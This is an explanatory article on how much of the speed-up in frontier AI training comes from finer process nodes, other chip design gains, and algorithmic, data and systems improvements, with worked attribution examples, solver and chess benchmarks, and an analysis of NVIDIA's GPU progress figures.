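# How Much Process Nodes, Other Hardware Gains and Algorithms Speed Up Frontier AI Training

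## What training speed and process nodes are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers train them on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, which process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per second, developers buy more chips, and researchers find ways to reach the same result with less arithmetic. If frontier training gets several times faster each year, how much of that comes from finer chip manufacturing, how much from other hardware changes, and how much from software?

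### Four meanings of training speed

The answer depends on what "faster" means. People use "training speed" for at least four quantities:

- the operations per second that a cluster performs;
- the days a cluster needs to finish a fixed calculation;
- the days a developer needs to train a model to a fixed capability, such as a given score on a test;
- the pace at which the best models improve from year to year.

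One of these measures can easily change without the others. If a developer doubles the number of chips in a cluster, operations per second roughly double, and a fixed calculation takes a little over half as long. But the developer may well use the extra capacity to train a larger model for as many weeks as before, in which case the only benefit is that the frontier advances faster. If a researcher instead finds a training recipe that reaches the same test score with half the arithmetic, the cluster is no faster and a fixed calculation takes just as long, but reaching that score takes half as many days.

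From here on, the main measure of training speed is the time to reach a fixed capability. Hardware and software improvements both affect this time, and it has a definite endpoint. They also affect the pace of the frontier, but that pace has no agreed unit and depends on how developers use the time they save.

### How a cluster trains a model

A model of this kind is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeats one step many times. In each step, the chips take a batch of examples, compute the model's prediction for each, measure the error, work out which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, and apply the changes. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, so developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time.

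A frontier model is too big to fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long to train it, so engineers divide the work among many. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different examples, and the groups average their corrections to the model before the next step. Within a group, engineers split the model so that each chip holds some of its layers, or a slice of every layer, and passes results to neighbouring chips. The chips therefore have to exchange data, and they can't calculate while waiting for it.

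*Training compute* is the total number of operations in a training run, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Peak throughput* is the most operations per second that a chip can perform according to its specification. *Utilisation* is the share of that peak that a run achieves. For example, a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second that averages 400 trillion has a utilisation of 40%. The length of a run is its training compute divided by the average number of operations per second that the whole cluster performs.

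Small delays can greatly reduce the speed-up from using many processors together. By Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be divided limits the speed-up from dividing the rest. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) puts the speed-up from 64 processors at only about 35 times when 1% of the time is spent on work that only one processor can do (the textbook formula gives 39). Training can be divided unusually well, but on thousands of chips even a tiny indivisible part noticeably limits the speed-up.

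A chip's peak throughput depends on the *number format*, meaning how many bits represent each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, and halving the bits usually doubles peak throughput. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, took advantage of this. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016. In 2017 it added Tensor Cores, units that only multiply and add small matrices. Each of the original Tensor Cores did 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle on 4×4 matrices. The 2024 version can handle numbers as short as four bits.

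Comparing an old chip's 16-bit figure with a new chip's 4-bit figure mixes faster hardware with coarser arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of NVIDIA's progress, for this reason. It moves from 16-bit to 4-bit figures over time, and its estimate is nearly double theirs. Since 2020, Tensor Cores have also had a special mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring entries are zero. Specification sheets may list the peak speed for this mode, which is not a reliable estimate of speed on ordinary, dense matrices. A shorter number format saves training time only if the model still learns properly with it, which depends partly on software.

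### What a node is

A *process node* is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. WikiChip's *Technology Node* defines it as a specific manufacturing process and its design rules. Node names once referred to actual lengths, but names such as "5 nm" and "N3" no longer do.

In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel Moore describes how node names stopped matching real dimensions. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the number in the name stood for two roughly equal dimensions: the length of a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off) and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Manufacturers shrank both by about 30% with each generation, which roughly halved a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fitted on the same piece of silicon. In the mid-1990s, chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than everything else, and the "130 nm" node had 70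 nm gates. Later, node names became smaller than the actual dimensions. Intel's "22 nm" transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, and half the distance between wires was 40 nm.

An industry roadmap from the engineering association IEEE gives a minimum distance of 48 nm between gates and 36 nm between wires for the "5 nm" node. EDACafe (2020) reports that, according to the same roadmap, "5 nm" would be an 18 nm node by the proper definition, which is half the minimum distance between wires.

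So the names show little more than the order of succession within one manufacturer's range, and the steps between them are uneven. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's recent datacentre chips, describes its 4 nm technology as an enhanced version of its 5 nm technology, with compatible design rules. Its next full generation is the one it sells as 3 nm, so the relevant comparison for nodes "below 4 nm" is usually with the 5 nm family.

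A new node offers more transistors per unit of area. It also improves the transistors themselves, so designers can get more speed at equal power or less power at equal speed. TSMC claims that its N2P process offers 18% more speed or 36% less power than its earlier N3E. A designer can take part of each gain but not both in full, so adding or multiplying the two figures overstates the node's benefit.

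### Why smaller transistors stopped getting much faster

For about thirty years designers did not face that choice. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard showed that if voltages shrink along with dimensions, transistors become smaller, faster and more economical all at once. The reasoning, which Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, summarise, fits in a few lines of arithmetic. Shrink every length and every voltage to 0.7 of its former value. Then 2.04 times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.43 times as often. The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage; capacitance also falls to 0.7, so the energy falls to 0.7³, or 0.343. Power per unit of area is the product of the three:

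2.04 × 1.43 × 0.343 = 1.00

The chip does almost three times as much switching and gets no hotter. Engineers call this *Dennard scaling*.

Dennard scaling failed because designers could not keep lowering the threshold voltage, below which a transistor is supposed to be off. Some current always leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and that shrinking the transistor does not change. Once leakage made up a sizeable part of a chip's power, designers could not lower the threshold much further. Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold makes the transistor slow. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130 nm generation.

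If the voltage instead stays fixed, the energy per switching event falls only to 0.7 of its previous value. Heat per square millimetre then changes by a factor of 2.04 × 1.43 × 0.7, so it roughly doubles with every generation. It rises by 43% even if the designer leaves the clock speed alone. Real nodes have done somewhat better than this idealised case because manufacturers found other ways to save energy, but heat per unit of area still rose. Hennessy and Patterson, who look at power per area rather than voltage, date the significant slowdown of Dennard scaling to 2007 and its virtual end to 2012.

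Designers responded with parallelism. Two arithmetic units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed and, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, use less power, because energy per operation falls as a circuit slows down. Many programs cannot use the extra units, but training can because its matrix multiplications break up into huge numbers of independent pieces. A finer node therefore helps AI chips mainly by making room for more arithmetic units and cutting the energy each operation takes, and less by raising clock speed.

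### Memory, die size and packaging

A new process node leaves less room for more units than its headline density suggests, because not everything on a chip shrinks equally. Besides logic, the circuits that calculate, a chip carries *SRAM*, a fast memory that keeps data right next to the logic and typically uses six transistors per bit. SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), a memory cell on TSMC's N3E process occupies 0.021 square micrometres, the same as on the 5 nm process before it, while logic kept shrinking much as before. WikiChip Fuse gives the example of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. At 5 nm it would measure 56 square millimetres, including 12.6 of memory. At 3 nm, on provisional figures, it would measure 44, with the memory unchanged. The whole chip would shrink by only 21%, although its logic would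 shrink by 28%.

SRAM is hard to shrink because each memory cell must hold its value firmly when left alone but change it when the chip writes a new one. Cheng Wang of the chip-design firm Flex Logix says in Semiconductor Engineering's *SRAM Scaling Issues and What Comes Next* that six transistors leave little room to do both. SRAM also started with smaller transistors than logic, so it had less room to shrink, and very small cells become vulnerable to stray particles that can flip a bit.

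LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* reports that TSMC raised SRAM density by 10% at 2 nm by shrinking the circuits around the cells. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* also lists a smaller cell, of 0.0175 square micrometres, but LaPedus and IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025), both reporting on the companies' conference presentations, give 0.021 again. If that figure is right, the cell has not shrunk since 5 nm.

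A large model's parameters don't fit in SRAM, so they sit in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed close to the processor and connected to it by a very wide link. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) describes a Samsung stack that has 12 layers of memory and 2,048 data pins, and moves 3.3 terabytes per second. HBM has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit throughput in NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of off-chip memory took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. When a chip's arithmetic speeds up more than its memory, the chip spends more of its time waiting for data, and lower utilisation cancels some of the gain in peak throughput.

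A lithography machine prints circuits through a patterned mask, and the largest area it can expose at once, the *reticle limit*, caps the size of a single die. NVIDIA's GPUs were close to that limit by 2024, when the company's Blackwell design joined separate dies through a fast link so that they work as one GPU. Such methods are called *advanced packaging*, and they include mounting dies side by side on a slab of silicon wiring and stacking them.

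Multiple dies, HBM, Tensor Cores and shorter number formats all belong to the *design gain*, the part of a chip's improvement that comes from how engineers lay it out and put it together. The *process gain* is the part that comes from denser, faster or less power-hungry transistors. The two are sometimes hard to separate. For example, Samsung now makes the bottom die of its HBM stack on an advanced logic process, which helps the memory run faster. On a specification sheet this looks like a packaging improvement, but it comes partly from a finer node.

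### Gains from software

The remaining sources of speed don't change the chips. An *algorithmic gain* is a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, achieved through a better model architecture, method of adjusting the parameters or training recipe. The best-known example is the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Using data to about 2019, OpenAI calculated that the Transformer beat seq2seq, a design from three years earlier, at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. That figure reflects one task and one unusually good idea, so it doesn't show the typical rate of algorithmic gains.

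A *data gain* has the same effect on training compute but comes from better training data. If a developer removes thousands of near-identical copies of a web page, the model no longer uses operations on text it can learn nothing more from, and it may reach the same test score sooner. Algorithmic and data gains are hard to tell apart in published models because developers tend to change both at once. OpenAI avoided this problem in its own comparisons on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by allowing no other training data.

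A *systems gain* reduces the hardware time wasted during training without changing the calculation. For example, software can send the first corrections to other chips while the rest are still being computed, which produces the same model in less time. This raises utilisation but does not change training compute, so a study that counts only operations misses the gain.

Improving one of the three can also worsen another. Suppose a new architecture needs half the operations but suits the chips less well, so utilisation drops from 40% to 30%. The run then takes two-thirds as long as before, instead of half as long.

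## How to divide a speed-up among its causes

The time needed to train a model to a fixed capability depends on four quantities:

T = C / (N × P × U)

Training time is T = C / (N × P × U), where C is the training compute that the capability requires, N is the number of chips, P is each chip's peak throughput and U is the utilisation. The equation follows from the definition of utilisation. Suppose a capability takes 31 trillion trillion operations, and a developer has 10,000 chips that each peak at 1,000 trillion operations per second and run at 40% utilisation. Training then takes about 90 days.

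Every source of speed changes one of these quantities. Algorithmic and data gains lower C, systems gains raise U, and buying more chips raises N. Better chips raise P by a factor equal to the process gain times the design gain.

Now suppose the developer doubles the number of chips and switches to a chip with 1.5 times the throughput, while researchers cut the compute needed to a third. If utilisation stays the same, training becomes 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 times as fast and takes 10 days instead of 90. To divide the credit, it makes more sense to compare these factors than to count the days each change saves, because the days saved depend on the order of the changes. Doubling the chips saves 45 days if it comes first (from 90 to 45) but only 10 if it comes last (from 20 to 10), even though it doubles the speed in both cases.

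Logarithms turn factors that multiply into shares that add up. The *log share* of the extra chips is ln 2 / ln 9, or about 32%. The faster chips get 18% and the software 50%. If the faster chips' factor of 1.5 consisted of a process gain of 1.2 and a design gain of 1.25, those gains would get about 8% and 10%.

P and U have to refer to the same number format. A chip that averages 400 trillion operations per second has a utilisation of 40% if its 16-bit peak is 1,000 trillion, but only 20% against an 8-bit peak of 2,000 trillion. An analyst who switches from the 16-bit peak to the 8-bit peak will wrongly conclude that chips became twice as fast and software half as efficient, even though the chip still averages 400 trillion operations per second.

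### Gains that need each other

Log shares are meaningful only if each factor multiplies speed by the same amount regardless of the others, and training in 8-bit numbers violates this condition. Suppose a new chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and a new training recipe keeps the model accurate in 8 bits. Together they double the training speed, but neither helps alone, because the old recipe fails in 8 bits and the old chip is no faster at 8-bit arithmetic.

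If we measure each contribution by removing it, the chip and the recipe are each worth a factor of 2, and together they multiply to 4, twice the real gain. If we add them one at a time, the whole gain goes to whichever comes second. *Shapley division*, a method from game theory, averages each contribution over all possible orders. Applied to logarithms, it gives the chip and the recipe half the gain each, a factor of √2, or about 1.41. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used this method to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data, averaging over all six orders in which the old values can be replaced with the new ones.

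Shapley shares always add up to the total, but they depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose the 8-bit chip needed both a new node and a new design. The node, the design and the recipe are then three indispensable contributions, so each gets the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Hardware's share rises from a half to two-thirds, though the chip and the recipe haven't changed. The shares also don't measure how much slower training would be without one of the causes. Without the chip, training would take twice as long, even though the chip's share in the two-way split is a factor of only 1.41.

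Splitting P into process and design has the same problem, because a new design uses the transistors that a new node supplies. A design with twice as many arithmetic units may not fit on the old node, because the die would exceed the reticle limit. Moving an old design to the new node leaves most of the added space unused.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that, compared with the old design on the old node, the old design is 1.2 times as fast on the new node, the new design is 1.3 times as fast on the old node, and the new design is twice as fast on the new node. Measured on the old design, the process gain is 1.2, or 26% of the total speed-up on a log scale. Measured on the new design, it is 2 / 1.3, or 1.54, which is 62%. Shapley division gives 44%. Choosing a single figure for the node's contribution properly requires measurements of both the old design on the new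 node and the new design on the old node, which chipmakers seldom build.

### Gains that grow with scale

Software gains raise a similar difficulty. The *compute-equivalent gain* of an innovation is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the same result without it. If this factor changes with the amount of training compute, the gain is a *scale-dependent gain*.

An architecture might be worth a factor of 2 in a small run and a factor of 20 in a run with 100 times the compute. If a developer adopted it and also scaled up 100-fold, matching the final model with the old architecture would take 100 × 20 = 2,000 times the original compute. An analyst can correctly count either change first, but the order affects theTOTAL attributed to each. Counting the architecture first gives it a factor of 2 and the extra compute a factor of 1,000, so the architecture's log share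 is 9%. Counting the compute first gives the compute a factor of 100 and the architecture a factor of 20, so the architecture's share is 39%.

Steady growth in compute can therefore look like steady algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines that developers switched from LSTMs, an older kind of language model, to Transformers in 2018, and afterwards only made the models bigger. If the Transformer's advantage were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at that of 2018, a common statistical method would find a further tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm after the switch. Controlled experiments, discussed later, test how much the gains from real innovations depend on scale.

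The share of progress attributed to algorithms also depends on the performance target. OpenAI estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that such estimates could vary by around a factor of ten depending on how difficult the target is. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithmic progress look small. They may be unable to reach a hard target at any affordable scale, and nearly all the improvement is then attributed to algorithms.

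Some new methods even do worse than old ones when compute is limited. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who added modern techniques to a neural network from 1989 and cut its error rate by more than half without using more compute or data. But a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern architecture for images, did poorly when he tried it with the same compute.

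### Counting the same work twice

Analysts can also count the same improvement under two causes. Byrnes suspects that this inflates some of the highest estimates of software progress. He has in mind a 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who guessed that efficiency improvements amounted to perhaps a factor of 4 per year. Byrnes takes this to imply a factor of at least 3,000 over seven years, and he can't find enough innovations to explain it.

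In one hypothetical example, Anthropic trains at 60% utilisation and then expands its cluster by half. The larger cluster has new communication problems, so utilisation drops to 40%, and the cluster does exactly as much work as the old one did. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilisation back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times faster. They can fairly claim a speed-up of 1.5. But an analyst who records 1.5 for the chips and another 1.5 for the software will multiply them and get 2.25, when training is only 1.5 times faster than at the start.

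In Byrnes's other example, Anthropic switches to a chip that supports a shorter number format, its staff adapt the training to it, and the price falls by a factor of 1.3. The staff may well call this an algorithmic improvement. But the chip's specification sheet already shows higher peak throughput per dollar, so multiplying hardware progress by software progress would then count the gain twice.

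In both cases Byrnes would credit the hardware. This gives the correct total, but it gives no credit to the engineers without whom the extra chips would have been useless, and Byrnes acknowledges that such a summary leaves out a lot of innovation. Shapley division would treat the larger cluster like the 8-bit chip and credit the chips and the software with √1.5, or about 1.22, each. Byrnes also points out that utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a developer who starts from 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising it.

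All this is partly guesswork about what Amodei meant. Byrnes doesn't know what Anthropic counts, and he says that he has no experience of training language models. The comments on his post add some evidence. One commenter lists published utilisation figures for large training projects:

| Project | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
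| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% |

The commenter says an AI model wrote most of the comment, so the list deserves some caution. If the list is right, utilisation has varied by less than a factor of two in six years, while clusters grew to tens of thousands of chips. Systems engineers would then have spent most of their effort keeping utilisation from falling, which fits Byrnes's account well. The same commenter thinks Byrnes greatly underrates algorithms, because the study he relies on tested only six innovations and the field has produced more than 40.

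Another reply is that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not an average over seven years. Byrnes reworded his text but doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when easy improvements were presumably more plentiful. The commenter suggested that the growing number of researchers might explain a faster pace today. Someone else pointed out that engineers have to re-optimise their software for every new chip, which makes hardware and software progress very hard to separate.

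Algorithms and data can depend on each other too. Recent models learn partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One commenter argued that the problems people write for this training would be useless without the method, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused more of the improvement.

Byrnes applies his own division to GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips in 168 hours, for about $43,000. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in 3 hours on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, for $73. Training became 56 times faster on a quarter as many chips, and nearly 600 times cheaper. Byrnes suggests that the fall in cost might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation for the hardware and 8 from better data. Their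 log shares are 28%, 25%, 14% and 33%. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, and Byrnes offers the rest as a plausibility check. Other factors with the same product would fit equally well.

### What would have happened without faster chips

Even a perfect division of the speed-up wouldn't show what caused the improvements. In the example at the start of this section, software cut the compute needed to a third, a log share of 50%, but researchers might not have found the same improvements on older, slower chips.

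The essayist Gwern Branwen raised this objection in a comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a post that compares the growth of training compute with estimates such as OpenAI's for AlexNet, which come from running newer algorithms against an old target. Gwern argues that these estimates treat hardware as though it only sped up the final version of an algorithm, when it also helped researchers find that version. He thinks most of the algorithmic innovations would never have happened if the price of computation had stayed the same. Researchers short of compute would have spent their time on hand-made tweaks of no lasting value. They couldn't have done the trial and error behind the successful ideas, and they would have tested any good ideas they did have on too small a scale for anyone to notice.

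Gwern imagines that chips had stopped improving in 2011, when a new high-end NVIDIA card had 3 gigabytes of memory. If hardware and algorithms each contributed half of the progress, independently, deep learning should have continued at half speed, and OpenAI would have produced GPT-4 about a decade late on a fleet of 2011 cards. Gwern finds this absurd and concludes that 50% is only a loose lower bound on hardware's causal role.

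Miles Brundage described the same mechanism earlier in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), which lists four connections between hardware and software. First, faster hardware lets a given algorithm perform better. Second, software for parallel computing lets researchers use more hardware. Third, either one can make a task run faster at the same quality. Fourth, faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more varied ones, in a given time, which speeds up the search for algorithms. An accounting identity can represent the first three but not the fourth, which makes C depend on the N and P of earlier years.

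Suppose that, in the same example, half of the software gain in logarithms, a factor of √3, depended on experiments that better and more numerous chips made possible. Freezing the hardware would then have reduced the total speed-up by a factor of 3 × √3, or 5.2. Hardware's causal share would therefore be 75%, even though its log share is 50%.

The direction of the effect Gwern describes is hard to dispute, but he doesn't measure its size. One commenter replied that software research needs many small runs more than a few enormous ones, so limits on the largest clusters might hardly slow it. Another recalled that DeepMind tried about 17 configurations before its Go program AlphaGo worked, and might have given up if each had cost twice as much. How much compute research needs is a question for models of future progress.

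Algorithms also influence hardware, because chip designers build what current algorithms need, as NVIDIA did with its Tensor Cores. If hardware and algorithms would each have been worse without the other, their causal shares of a speed-up can add up to more than 100%.

### Old programs on new machines

Researchers in other fields have directly tested how a speed-up divides between hardware and software by timing old and new programs on both old and new computers. A complete test has four combinations, and the two that mix old and new show whether the hardware and software gains are independent.

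Linear programming has a long record of such comparisons. It finds the best values for many quantities under given limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. In integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder. The software developer Robert Bixby and colleagues concluded around 2002 that machines had become 1,000 times faster in about a decade and that better algorithms had added another factor of 1,000.

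Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for the following two decades in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. To measure the hardware gain, they ran unchanged code on a Pentium III and a modern Intel processor. According to their slides on the study, 16 test problems took an average of 1,146 seconds on the old machine and 56 on the new one, a factor of about 20. To measure the algorithmic gain, they ran old and new programs on the modern machine and took the fastest program from each period for each problem. Linear programming had become about 9 times faster and integer programming about 50 times. Multiplying these by the hardware gain gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times. Algorithms therefore have a log share of 42% in linear programming and 57% in integer programming.

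These shares are less reliable than they look. The new programs would not run on the old computer, so one of the four combinations is missing. (Erdil and Besiroglu wrongly say that the study tested all four.) The new programs could use up to eight processor cores, which old programs mostly can't, so any gain from the extra cores counts as algorithmic progress. The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations could solve within a day. In a standard collection of 240 problems, no old program could solve 149 even on the modern machine, while the new ones took 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues show that counting these failures differently can produce almost any speed-up. If a failed attempt counts as having taken the full time allowed, the speed-up is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours.

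The choice of problems and periods matters as much. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), OpenAI's study of AlexNet, includes a comparison of integer programming software on 1,892 problems with the hardware held fixed. The software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a total speed-up of several hundred thousand times.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, managed all four combinations. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a long list of logical conditions true at once. They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran them on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem. Out of 200 problems, the solvers of each group solved on average:

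| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone adds 27 solved problems and new software alone adds 41, but the two together add 138. About half of the improvement, 70 problems, appears only when both are new. A Shapley division of the 138 gives hardware 45% and software 55%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the similar results from new hardware alone and new software alone as evidence that algorithms mattered as much as hardware. That comparison is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out the half of the improvement that requires both.

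The new computer helped some solvers much more than others. The oldest, Grasp, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019, went from 77 to 195. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern processors.

Chess allows a finer test of this kind of adaptation. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on hardware of its own era, and the experimenter measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on hardware of its own era, and the experimenter measures how much compute the old program needs to win. Suppose the new program needs 1% of the old hardware's compute,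 but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware's compute. Software is then 100 times better at the old scale and 10,000 times better at the new one, and the difference comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

A forum contributor called hippke carried out part of this plan in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He first played the 1990s program Rebel against Stockfish, one of the strongest current programs. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match could not show how far behind Rebel was. He then compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one, while computers of similar price had become about 8 times faster. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, or log shares of 63% and 37%. In rating points, he attributes 50–70% of the progress to software. He played only very fast games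 and covered only eight years. Adamczewski's 2022 analysis, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite, found that hardware had been about twice as important as software in the history of computer chess.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimated that today's Stockfish, running on a 1994 personal computer, would play as well as the supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion in 1997. Chess programs that use neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines, so some of their advantage over older programs exists only because hardware improved.

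All these fields have had decades of active competition between programs, so they may overstate how much software usually contributes. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson, who found that about half of all families of algorithms had hardly improved. The complete test is also far harder to run for frontier AI, because training an old recipe at today's scale would take as much compute as training a new frontier model, and a new recipe may need number formats or memory that old chips lack.

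## Chip specifications over time: process gain against design gain

A chip's specification sheet gives its peak throughput, the P in T = C / (N × P × U), and usually its node, die area and power. These sheets are cruder evidence than timed programs, but they cover almost every GPU of the past twenty years. Engineers have used them to split the growth of P into process gain and design gain, and have reached nearly opposite results. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, credits finer nodes with about an eighth of his company's progress on a log scale. Two Princeton researchers found that better transistors explained almost all the progress in several older families of chips.

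### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with the H100 of a decade later. The K20X peaks at 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 4,000 trillion, about 1,000 times as many. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200, which peaks at 20,000 trillion, about 5,000 times the K20X. He split both gains into approximate factors, from which the log shares follow:

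| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Log share | K20X to B200 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Die size | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 100% |

Number formats matter so much because the energy needed for a multiplication grows faster than the length of the numbers. The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit ones. According to Dally's slides, a 32-bit integer multiplication on a 45 nm process takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, roughly a sixteenth as much. This may be where his factor of 16 comes from. He adds only a factor of 2 for the B200's step to 4 bits.

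Complex instructions reduce the share of energy a GPU spends on overhead. Fetching an instruction, decoding it and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy goes to overhead. A Tensor Core instruction has the same 30-picojoule overhead but does 110 picojoules of arithmetic.

The process factor covers the move from 28 nm to 16, 7 and then 5 nm, and to 4 nm for the B200. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's own report of the 2023 talk, Merritt stresses that this move contributed little compared with earlier decades, when engineers could essentially rely on transistors getting smaller and faster.

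### Does the breakdown apply to training?

Dally's charts show inference, the use of a finished model, and his peak figures suit inference better than training. The H100's 4,000 trillion operations assume 8-bit numbers and matrices in which half the entries are zero. For dense 16-bit matrices, Dally lists 1,000 trillion. By that measure, the H100 is about 254 times as fast as the K20X, which had no 16-bit hardware and worked in 32 bits, and the process factor of 2.5 makes up 17% of the gain. For the B200, Dally's slides advertise a 30-fold improvement in inference but only a fourfold improvement in training.

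Part of the gain also comes from using more electricity. Dally puts the improvement in energy efficiency at 1,250 times, a quarter of the 5,000-fold gain, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the K20X. The doubled die area can account for a factor of 2. The other factor of 2 comes from higher power per square millimetre, which Dally doesn't list separately, so one or more of his listed factors must include it.

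NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the answer too, because TSMC also sells its nodes to NVIDIA's competitors. Dally's figures may still be right, but his slides don't derive them, and the 2.5 for process is hard to interpret. It can't be the increase in transistor density, which was about three times as large. It exactly matches the increase in clock speed in NVIDIA's specifications, from 732 MHz for the K20X to 1,830 MHz for the H100's Tensor Cores. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, Dally's process gain includes the faster switching and leaves out the extra transistors.

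### Crediting density to the process

NVIDIA's specifications for the two chips allow a direct calculation of density:

| | Transistors | Die area | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 7.1 billion | 551 mm² | 12.9 million |
| H100 | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98.3 million |

Density therefore rose by a factor of 7.6. That is plausible for the nodes involved, since *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a circuit shrinks to about a fifth of its area between 16 nm and 5 nm alone.

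If a chip's throughput rises in proportion to its transistors per square millimetre, crediting that density to the process raises the process gain from Dally's 2.5 to 7.6. If his 2.5 stands for clock speed, and we credit that to the process too, the process gain becomes 7.6 × 2.5, or about 19.

| What counts as process gain | Factor | Share of the sparse 8-bit gain (1,015 times) | Share of the dense 16-bit gain (254 times) |
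|---|---|---|---|
| Dally's estimate | 2.5 | 13% | 17% |
| Density | 7.6 | 29% | 37% |
| Density and clock speed | 19 | 43% | 53% |

The density figures are upper estimates. A modern die packed with copies of the K20X's circuits would overheat, because shrinking a circuit reduces its power less than its area. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a circuit from 16 nm to 5 nm cuts its area by a factor of 5.3 but its power by a factor of only 3. Treating the whole increase in clock speed as process gain also overstates the contribution of process, because clock speed depends on circuit design and on the chip's power limit, which rose from 235 watts for the K20X to 700 watts for the H100.

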